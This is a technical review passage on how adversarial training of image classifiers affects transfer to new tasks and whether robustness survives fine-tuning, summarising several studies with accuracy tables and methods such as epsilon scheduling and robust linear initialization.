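Salman and colleagues pretrained four networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide. They trained each one normally and against ℓ2 attacks with nine limits, from ε = 0.01 to ε = 5. They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets, using both fixed features and full fine-tuning. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and ε using one set of random seeds, then measured accuracy over ten trials with other seeds. The next table shows the results for seven of the datasets.

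| New task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, adversarial | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
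| Cat and dog breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12 datasets, though by less than 0.3 points on three. The differences were much smaller with full fine-tuning, which can replace features that do not suit the new task. The gain was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.4 points elsewhere.

Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 networks as starting points for object detection, which locates and names the objects in a picture, and for instance segmentation, which marks the outline of each object. The best adversarially trained starting point beat the ordinary one on both detection benchmarks and the segmentation benchmark. However, one of these comparisons was between the best of twelve adversarially trained networks and a single ordinary one. In another, a different ordinary ResNet-50,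 for which the detection software had been tuned, scored slightly higher than the best adversarially trained network.

The table above compares the best network of each kind, and the two may have different architectures. When both are ResNet-50s with fixed features, adversarial training still adds 21.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on aircraft. But on six of the 12 datasets it adds less than one point or nothing. On food, for example, the gain is 0.5 points, compared with 3.6 in the table.

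Much of this difference comes from the widest network. Training it with ε = 0.01 instead of ordinary training raised its fixed-feature accuracy by 4.2 points on food and 15.2 points on CIFAR-100. But that limit lets an attacker change a single colour value by only about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and training the network half as wide with the same limit slightly lowered its accuracy on both datasets. Robustness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gain. The ordinary version of the widest network may have been an unusually poor source of features.

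### Source accuracy and width

According to Salman and colleagues, adversarial training helps transfer by increasing robustness but hurts it by reducing ImageNet accuracy. To test this, they trained six other architectures with ε = 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% among ordinary networks.

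Adversarial training reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the weakest of the six networks from 61.0% to 41.0%. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning rose from 95.6% to 96.0%, but its accuracy on cat and dog breeds fell from 82.7% to 64.9%.

Adversarially trained networks also benefited more from extra width. With ε = 3 and fixed features, their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.4% for ResNet-50, 80.6% at twice the width and 81.1% at four times the width. Ordinary networks reached 57.9%, 60.1% and 57.7% at the same widths. Their drop at four times the width may have the same cause as the jump at ε = 0.01, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the adversarially trained networks' steady rise.

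### The choice of ε and the resolution of the pictures

The best limit for the attacks differs greatly between tasks. The next table gives accuracy with fixed ResNet-50 features, as well as the networks' ImageNet accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 75.8% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 65.6% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
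| Cars | 44.5% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 49.2% | 45.4% | 37.1% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 90.9% | 91.1% | 87.8% | 82.5% |

Of the limits tested, the best ε was 3 for CIFAR-100 and 0.03 for cat and dog breeds. On bird species, a network trained with ε = 3 was 11 points less accurate than an ordinary network. The advantage of adversarial training therefore depends partly on choosing ε separately for each task.

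Salman and colleagues use an artificial dataset to illustrate how a large ε can reduce accuracy. Pictures in one class are entirely black, and pictures in the other are black except for one pixel with brightness δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network should be able to separate the classes however small δ is. But if ε is at least δ, an attacker can switch the pixel on or off, turning a picture of one class into the other. A network trained to ignore all changes of that size would compute the same features for both classes, so no classifier using those features could tell the classes apart.

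Resolution matters because developers enlarge small pictures to the size of ImageNet pictures before transfer. Suppose that two classes differ by δ in one pixel, and that enlarging a picture from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels copies each pixel into an 8 × 8 block. The classes then differ in 64 pixels, and the ℓ2 size of the difference grows from δ to √64 × δ = 8δ. With δ = 0.5, the size grows from 0.5, which is within an ε of 3, to 4, which exceeds it.

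To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again. With fixed ResNet-50 features, the best ε was then at least 1 on every dataset. The advantage of adversarial training grew on all ten datasets that originally had larger pictures. On cat and dog breeds, it rose from 0.35 points to 16.2 points, as accuracy was 70.2% with adversarial training and 54.0% without it.

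Low resolution therefore probably explains much of the large advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiment does not show exactly why, because shrinking a picture has two effects. It removes fine detail that features trained with a large ε would ignore anyway, and it gives the ordinary network blurred pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, used the same ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet with ε = 3, for every new task rather than choosing ε separately for each. They retrained little more than its last layer. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on low-resolution datasets, such as photographed house numbers (76.9% against 50.5%), but less accurate on birds (35.9% against 53.6%), dog breeds (66.3% against 88.4%), cars, flowers and indoor scenes.

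Terzi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between tasks, arguing that adversarial training helps more when the new dataset is less like the source data. In their ImageNet experiments, the datasets least like ImageNet also had low resolution, so the results don't show whether distance or resolution explains the pattern. Their experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more informative because the two datasets have the same resolution. Adversarially trained features were more accurate for transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (44.9% against 35.8%), but ordinary features were more accurate in the reverse direction (80.2% against 74.5%). An ordinary network trained on ten classes may discard information needed to distinguish a hundred.

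### Small target datasets

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied how the advantage depends on the amount of data for the new task. They retrained the last layers of ResNet-50 networks on random samples from six datasets, without attacks. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary source network, listed first in each cell, with that of one trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3.

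| New task | 100 images | 1,600 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% / 51.9% | 79.7% / 83.8% | 95.4% / 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% / 8.5% | 37.9% / 45.6% | 78.5% / 79.2% |
| House numbers | 23.5% / 37.9% | 62.1% / 77.8% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 68.7% / 83.8% | 94.5% / 97.1% | 99.2% / 99.4% |
| Japanese characters | 34.3% / 51.8% | 74.1% / 85.0% | 98.1% / 98.4% |
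| Clothing | 66.1% / 71.8% | 85.4% / 87.6% | 94.5% / 94.7% |

The gains from adversarial pretraining reached 17 points with 100 images but were below one point with the full datasets, which contain at least 50,000 images. With that much data, a network trained from scratch beat both pretrained networks on house numbers, handwritten digits and Japanese characters. Adversarial pretraining therefore helped most with small datasets, where developers most need transfer learning.

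Adversarial pretraining also made learning faster. With 3,200 images, the adversarially pretrained network was more accurate on all six datasets after 11 and 21 passes through the data. Adversarial pretraining takes far more computation than ordinary pretraining, but a developer who downloads an existing network does not have to repeat it. Utrera and colleagues also found that pretraining with one attack step per image gave almost as large a gain as twenty steps, while pretraining with random noise gave a smaller one.

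All six datasets contain images of at most 32 × 32 pixels, which were enlarged before training. So these results do not show whether training on 100 detailed photographs would give a similar advantage.

### Why the features might transfer

One possible reason is that ordinary networks rely on non-robust features, the faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues, many of which are specific to the source data. Adversarial training would then leave more general features, such as shapes. Utrera and colleagues tested this on Stylized ImageNet, in which pictures keep their shapes but take on the textures of paintings. Without further training, the adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of these pictures correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on them, the adversarially trained network reached 64.2% and the ordinary one 36.1%.

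However, a preference for shape cannot be the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues also pretrained networks on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages the use of texture. These networks transferred worse than adversarially trained ones on every dataset in the comparison.

Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images most influenced each prediction, by estimating how the prediction would change if a training image had slightly more weight. After transfer to CIFAR-10 with 3,200 images, the most influential image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases with adversarial pretraining and 55.1% without. This could help explain why a few examples are enough, since an image of an orange truck mainly affects predictions for similar trucks. But it doesn't explain why adversarial training produces features that behave this way.

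Terzi and colleagues offer an explanation based on information theory. For a small ε, the most that an attacker can change the distribution of a network's features, measured by the KL divergence, is about

(ε²/2) × λ

where λ measures the features' sensitivity to the input in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial training makes λ small. Terzi and colleagues argue that this also reduces the information that the network's weights contain about the source dataset, and so makes the features less specialized. At the same time, researchers can reconstruct recognizable pictures from adversarially trained features, so these features evidently retain details that the source task does not need. The argument gives a reason to expect better transfer, but it does not prove higher accuracy on any particular task.

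Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, do prove an advantage, though for a much simpler model. There are T source tasks with two classes each, labelled 1 and −1. An input in task t is

x = y μₜ + noise

where the vectors μₜ of all the tasks lie in the same small subspace of the input space. This subspace is the knowledge to be transferred. For each task, the learner looks for a vector β of length at most 1 that makes the average of y(β·x) as large as possible. This average equals β·m, where m is the average of yx over the training examples. The learner then combines the vectors from all the tasks to estimate the subspace, and needs only a few examples to fit a classifier for a new task within it.

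In ordinary training, the best β points in the direction of m and has length 1. Every task therefore counts equally, including hard ones in which m is mostly noise. An ℓ2 attacker can reduce the average by ε‖β‖, so adversarial training maximizes

β·m − ε‖β‖

For a β of a given length, the highest possible value is ‖β‖ × (‖m‖ − ε). If ‖m‖ is greater than ε, the best β is the same as before. If ‖m‖ is smaller than ε, the best β is zero and the task drops out. With a suitable ε, the learner estimates the subspace only from the easy tasks, where the signal is clear. If all the tasks are equally hard, adversarial training either keeps them all or drops them all, so it doesn't help.

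An ℓ∞ attacker instead reduces the average by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of β. The learner then ignores every coordinate where m is smaller than ε. This helps if only a few input coordinates matter, because the others just add noise.

In both cases, adversarial training helps by reducing the noise from limited source data, so in this model the advantage disappears as the source data grow. Experiments do not fit this prediction well. Deng and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on only 10% of ImageNet and found that adversarial training with ε = 1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.0% to 62.6%, a gain of 11.6 points. Salman and colleagues pretrained the same architecture on all of ImageNet with the same ε and measured a gain of 18.0 points. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the larger gain with more data suggests that noise reduction is not the main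 cause.

Adversarial pretraining does not always improve accuracy in theory either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights, and finds that adversarial pretraining can reduce clean accuracy on such tasks even with unlimited data.

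### Newer networks

The experiments from 2020 used convolutional networks trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. Developers now often start from vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate them using attention, or from models trained on unlabelled pictures or on pictures with captions. Recent evidence on these models is mostly indirect and does not show the same advantage.

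*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids of the two on six datasets. It also uses adversarial training during fine-tuning, and tests the networks on both clean and perturbed pictures. Adversarial pretraining clearly did best when fine-tuning used little computation, which resembles the faster learning that Utrera and colleagues found. With longer fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining on labelled pictures did best. Adversarial pretraining also had limited benefits in larger networks, whereas Salman and colleagues had found steady gains with width. But only five of the 40 networks were adversarially pretrained, all on the standard version of ImageNet, while some of the others were pretrained on much larger datasets.

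The usual test for models trained on captioned pictures is zero-shot classification. Without any training on the new task, the model picks the class whose written description best matches a picture. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, ΔCLIP, with attacks on its pictures throughout pretraining. The table compares ΔCLIP's clean accuracy with that of two ordinary models, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, and of two versions of OpenAI's CLIP after brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, one using TeCoA and the other FARE.

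| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 59.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP after TeCoA | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| CLIP after FARE | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |

ΔCLIP is more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on sketches but much less accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify. Adversarial training may not be the reason for either difference. ΔCLIP is a larger model, trained on more pictures and partly on machine-written captions, and OpenCLIP, which was trained in the ordinary way, does no better than ΔCLIP on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues show that a robust model can be almost as accurate on clean images as ordinary models, but they don't show that adversarial pretraining raises clean accuracy.

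The comparison is fairer for brief adversarial fine-tuning, because the starting model is the same. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, but by 51 points on ImageNet-A and 29 on ObjectNet. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports a similar problem when one CLIP model serves as a teacher for another. Adversarially fine-tuning the teacher beforehand improved accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but sharply reduced performance on several other datasets.

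## Does robustness survive adaptation to a new task?

A developer who adapts an adversarially trained network to a new task may want the new model to resist attacks too, preferably without repeating adversarial training, which often takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training. Part of the robustness survives if the developer freezes the pretrained features, but ordinary fine-tuning can remove nearly all of it. Several methods try to preserve robustness during adaptation or rebuild it on the new task.

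### A new final layer on robust features

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested which layers make adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks robust. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights and retrained those blocks on unaltered images. Robust accuracy did not fall when they retrained only the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. The robustness therefore comes mainly from the features, not from the layer that turns them into labels.

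A short calculation shows why a new final layer can inherit robustness. Suppose that the layer gives class k the score wₖ·z, where z is the list of features. If an attack moves the features by Δz, the lead of the correct class y over class k changes by at most

‖w_y − wₖ‖ × ‖Δz‖

If the lead is 3 and ‖w_y − wₖ‖ is 2, the attacker has to move the features by at least 1.5 to make the classifier choose k. Adversarial training produces features that move little under attack, and freezing them preserves this property. Full fine-tuning on unaltered pictures does not protect it, because the loss does not penalize features that move far. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described predict the labels well, so the network learns to use them again.

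The next table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy after Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using unattacked images. The attack limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR sources and 5/255 for ImageNet.

| Source → target | Ordinary source network | Adversarially trained source network |
|---|---|---|
| Half the CIFAR-100 classes → the same half | 80.2% / 0.0% | 65.0% / 25.2% |
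| Half the CIFAR-100 classes → the other half | 71.4% / 0.0% | 58.5% / 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.1% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.7% / 0.0% | 41.6% / 11.6% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.5% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 22.7% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.8% / 0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% |

Robust accuracy was lower on new classes than on the classes the network was originally trained on. Adversarial training limited how far attacks could move the features of source images, but attacks may move the features of unfamiliar images further. The transferred networks were also much less robust than networks trained adversarially on the target data. On CIFAR-10, for example, transfer from CIFAR-100 gave 17.7% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

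With few images per class, frozen robust features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the target, whether that training started from scratch or from the robust ImageNet network. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy than frozen features but lower clean accuracy, and it took about three times as long.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that a larger classifier on top of the features can look robust when it is not. Adding five layers on top of ordinary ImageNet features raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under a standard attack from 0% to 6.6%. The classifier fitted the data so closely that its loss became almost flat, which probably left the attack without a useful gradient. An attack with a different loss brought accuracy back to 0%. With robust features, robust accuracy held up against this second attack too.

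### Penalizing drift from the robust features

Freezing the features costs clean accuracy: 72.1% on CIFAR-10 in the table above, compared with 83.1% for ordinary features. To recover some of it, Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called learning without forgetting. It updates all the weights but penalizes features that differ from the original ones:

minimize over θ and w: average of [ L(θ, w, x, y) + γ ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖ ]

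Here θ stands for the weights that compute the features and w for those of the final layer. z(x) is the current feature list for a target picture, z₀(x) is the list that the original robust network gives, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training has three stages:

1. Run every target picture through the robust network once and store its features.
2. Train only the new final layer for 10,000 steps.
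3. Train the feature layers as well for another 10,000 steps, with the penalty.

All the pictures are unaltered, so the developer never has to compute an attack. The results for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 were:

| Penalty γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
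| Frozen features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With almost no penalty, fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness. At γ = 0.005, clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with frozen features, and robust accuracy was practically the same. The penalty limits changes to the features only on unaltered images. The experiments provide evidence that the features also change little under attack, but nothing guarantees it.

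### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of robustness step by step. They fine-tuned a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining, without attacks, producing 231 models with seven methods on six datasets. The methods were full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, and five parameter-efficient methods, which update a small part of the network or add small trainable modules. The attacks had a limit of only 1/255 because the starting network had no adversarial training.

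On Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. The early rise is partly unavoidable, since a network with a random final layer gets almost everything wrong even without an attack. But clean accuracy stayed high during the later fall, so the network was becoming easier to attack.

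To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy throughout training and measured the area under the curve formed by the best combinations, which would be 1 for a perfect model. BitFit, which updates only the network's bias terms, had the largest area on CIFAR-10 (0.21) and CIFAR-100 (0.10). Compacter, which adds small modules near the attention layers, had the largest on Caltech256 (0.34), bird species (0.15) and dog breeds (0.09). Training only the last layer had the smallest area on three of the five datasets. This is compatible with the results of Shafahi and colleagues, because freezing the earlier layers can only preserve robustness that their features already have.

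When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested on others, accuracy levelled off instead of falling steeply after a peak, as robustness to attacks did. A developer who tests only on natural shifts like these could therefore miss the loss of robustness to attacks.

### Object detection and segmentation

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, asked a similar question about tasks other than classification, but studied robustness to 15 image corruptions rather than to attacks. Two of their ResNet-50 networks had extra training on altered ImageNet pictures, using the methods ANT and DeepAug+. They compared these with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size.

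The table shows how much of its clean score each system lost on corrupted images when the pretrained network stayed frozen. Each cell gives the drop for object detection, then for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

| Pretrained network | Noise | Blur | Digital changes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36% / 49% | 44% / 29% | 21% / 17% | 18% / 26% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 22% / 18% | 39% / 23% | 18% / 13% | 16% / 26% |
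| ResNet-50 with DeepAug+ | 16% / 20% | 29% / 19% | 15% / 13% | 11% / 19% |
| Ordinary Swin-T | 18% / 14% | 38% / 24% | 18% / 16% | 10% / 14% |

Much of the robustness from ImageNet thus carried over with frozen features. After full fine-tuning, the two specially trained ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one on both tasks, but Swin-T lost the least. On CIFAR-10, though, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the four. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but cannot change the architecture. But they compared only two architectures, so the advantage may be specific to Swin.

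Yamada and Otani also fully fine-tuned four of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had published. The network trained with the smallest perturbation limit, ε = 0.1, lost the least on corrupted ImageNet pictures but the most on corrupted pictures in the new tasks. Networks trained with larger limits lost a smaller share of their scores in the new tasks, but their scores on clean pictures were also lower. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness to transfer, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that the ranking on corrupted ImageNet pictures does not predict the ranking after fine-tuning. The results do not show whether the fine-tuned detectors would resist attacks.

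### Adversarial fine-tuning on the new task

A developer with enough compute to generate attacks on the target data can fine-tune adversarially. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested six ways of doing this with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and found that the results depended heavily on the starting network. With ordinary pretrained networks, training only the last layer gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, and no parameter-efficient method exceeded 20% on Caltech256. Starting from CLIP, an ordinary model pretrained on far more data, did not help.

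Hua and colleagues then separated inherited robustness from new robustness by fine-tuning the same robust network with and without attacks. With a Swin network on Caltech256, adversarial fine-tuning supplied 99% of the final robustness when it updated all the weights, but only 13% when it updated just the last layer. Full fine-tuning had evidently lost almost all the inherited robustness and had to rebuild it. Training just the last layer gave the highest robust accuracy of the six methods on Caltech256 but was far behind on CIFAR-10, probably because the frozen features did not suit the small images.

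Their method, robust linear initialization (RoLI), combines the two approaches:

1. Freeze the robust network and train a new final layer on attacked target pictures.
2. Starting from that layer, fine-tune the network on attacked pictures.

By the second stage, the final layer already works with the robust features, so training is likely to change them less. On average across five datasets, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4 points compared with starting from a random final layer.

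### Epsilon scheduling for non-robust models

Nearly all widely used public models have only had ordinary pretraining. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when developers fine-tune such models adversarially. Even with a perturbation limit of 1/255, clean accuracy could be up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. With a limit of 4/255, a Swin network reached only 7.7% clean accuracy at classifying aircraft models, so it had barely learned the task.

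The problem begins early in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out pictures rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, it did not rise until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer the delay, the lower the final clean accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. A likely reason is that an attacker can easily manipulate a non-robust network's features, so attacked pictures contain little usable information about the label, and training distorts the pretrained features before the network has learned the task.

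Epsilon scheduling lets the network learn the task first. If ε_goal is the final limit, the limit in epoch t is

- 0 for t < T₁
- ε_goal × (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- ε_goal for t ≥ T₂

Ngnawé and colleagues used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a final limit of 8/255, the network trains on unaltered images at first, on attacks of about 2.6/255 in epoch 20, and on attacks of the full 8/255 from epoch 37. They chose both values based on measurements of the delay and used them for every model and dataset.

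The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for a non-robust Swin network.

| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 4.2% / 2.7% | 69.2% / 22.4% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% | 13.2% / 5.6% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Bird species | 72.3% / 41.9% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 45.9% / 13.6% | 74.8% / 21.1% |
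| Dog breeds | 61.9% / 26.9% | 72.7% / 24.3% | 46.1% / 11.1% | 60.5% / 8.7% |
| Caltech256 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% | 68.9% / 38.1% | 80.3% / 38.7% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy for all six models on all five datasets, at both limits. At 4/255, the fixed limit still gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, mostly on datasets where it had not failed badly. At 8/255, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in nearly every combination. Most of these figures come from a ten-step attack, not the stricter AutoAttack.

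Ngnawé and colleagues also report "expected robustness", the average accuracy over attack limits from zero to ε_goal. The schedule improved this average in every combination. For birds at 4/255, it rose from 57.6% to 63.8%, although robust accuracy at the full limit hardly changed. The measure is useful if many inputs are altered slightly or not at all. Robust accuracy at ε_goal is still the relevant figure for a determined attacker, who has no reason to stay below the full limit.

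The shape of the schedule matters. Switching directly from zero to the full limit usually made accuracy collapse, and it recovered only if the switch came early. Choosing a random limit for each epoch often failed too, because strong attacks could come too soon. A steady increase over all 50 epochs worked almost as well as the full schedule.

The schedule weakens the case that robust pretraining is indispensable, but robust pretraining can still help. On aircraft at 4/255, a non-robust ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained with the schedule had 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt fine-tuned with a fixed limit had 78.3% and 62.0%. On cars, however, a non-robust ConvNeXt from CLIP reached 90.9% and 74.1% with the schedule, better than the adversarially pretrained network's 86.1% and 68.4%. With a fixed limit, the CLIP network reached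 only 2.8% clean accuracy. The earlier finding that CLIP is a poor starting point for adversarial fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on the training method.

### Reusing one defence for several tasks

Adversarial fine-tuning on each new task takes a lot of computation, and some recent methods are designed to do it only once. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* explains that developers usually fine-tune CLIP models adversarially on a single dataset and hope that the robustness extends to others. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) finds that robustness across other datasets and domain shifts improved significantly when adversarial fine-tuning kept CLIP's pretraining loss, which matches pictures with text, instead of using an ordinary classification loss.

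Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, consider an attacker who downloads a public encoder, the part of a model that computes features. The attacker uses it to design a perturbation without knowing which tasks other developers will use it for. Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders with different pretraining methods, both fine-tuned adversarially. The defender trains the third on unaltered local data. If m is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label, its vote has a weight proportional to

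m × e^(3(m − 0.5))

A classifier with m = 0.9 therefore gets about six times the weight of one with m = 0.5. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on ordinary pictures, and the other two will be more confident on attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 10/255. With adversarial fine-tuning on photographed house numbers, ZePAD raised average clean accuracy on that task from 66.4% to 94.6% and robust accuracy from 13.1% to 87.0%. When the fine-tuning used CIFAR-10 instead, accuracy on the house numbers was 77.1% clean and 59.5% robust, so the defence carried over to the new task but lost part of its effect.

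An ablation of ZePAD suggests that much of its benefit comes from combining encoders. For one encoder on animal images, robust accuracy was 35.5% without any defence, 59.4% with three encoders but no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full method. An attack designed for one encoder transfers imperfectly to the others, so the main experiments do not show how ZePAD would perform against perturbations designed for all three together.

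Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, did test attacks designed for the defended model. They worked with robot policies that turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. They first fine-tuned a policy's vision encoder adversarially on one set of tasks and recorded the change in its weights:

Δ = robust weights − original weights

They then added Δ to the vision encoder of a policy for other tasks. This requires no attacks on the new tasks, but both encoders must have the same architecture and starting weights. With adversarial patches in both cameras' images, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one set of new tasks and from 10.0% to 68.6% on a set of longer tasks.

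Averaging the changes from two sets of source tasks worked less well, with success rates of 76.6% and 62.0%. The two changes were nearly perpendicular, so their average had a length of 7.8, compared with a mean length of 10.6 for the changes themselves. Scaling the average up to a length of 10.6 raised the success rates to 95.4% and 79.4%, with little or no loss on clean pictures.

When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches against the defended policies, these rates fell to 81.2% and 46.6%. Adversarial fine-tuning directly on the new tasks gave similar rates, 85.4% and 43.8%. In trials with a physical robot and printed patches, the transferred defence raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%. The defence's effectiveness also depends on the attack used in training. An older policy, adversarially fine-tuned on the target tasks, had a 60.4% success rate against the patches it had trained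 on, but only 2.8% against an attack that disrupts the model's attention.

### Adaptation without changing the weights

Transformers can also adapt to a task using only labelled examples in their input. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, from October 2026, Soichiro Kumano proved that robustness can survive this kind of adaptation in a simplified setting. Every task has two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and its inputs have the form

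x = y U a

where a is a normally distributed vector with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a random rotation. All tasks share μ and Σ, and only the rotation differs. The model sees N unaltered examples of a task and then has to label one more input, which an attacker may move by an ℓ2 distance smaller than the length of μ.

No classifier can resist this attacker better than one that gives the features, before rotation, the weights

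(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attack limit. To see its effect, take two independent features, a strong one with mean 1 and variance 1 and a faint one with mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 5. With an attack limit of 0.38, τ is 0.5 and the best weights are about 0.67 and 0.37. The change lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 87% but raises robust accuracy from 52% to 75%.

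The transformer must compute these weights for each new rotation from the examples alone. Kumano studies linear transformers, which leave out the softmax that ordinary transformers use in attention. Each layer can combine the examples' estimated mean and covariance once more, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. This is enough to produce the weights if L is at least the number of different variances among the features that carry signal, which is two in the example above.

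Suppose that adversarial pretraining on T tasks finds the weights with the lowest training loss. With high probability, the model's robust error on a new task then exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N

This bound goes to zero only if the number of pretraining tasks and the number of examples per task both grow. If the features have at least two different variances, ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited data, because it learns the weights for τ = 0, which are wrong when there is an attacker.

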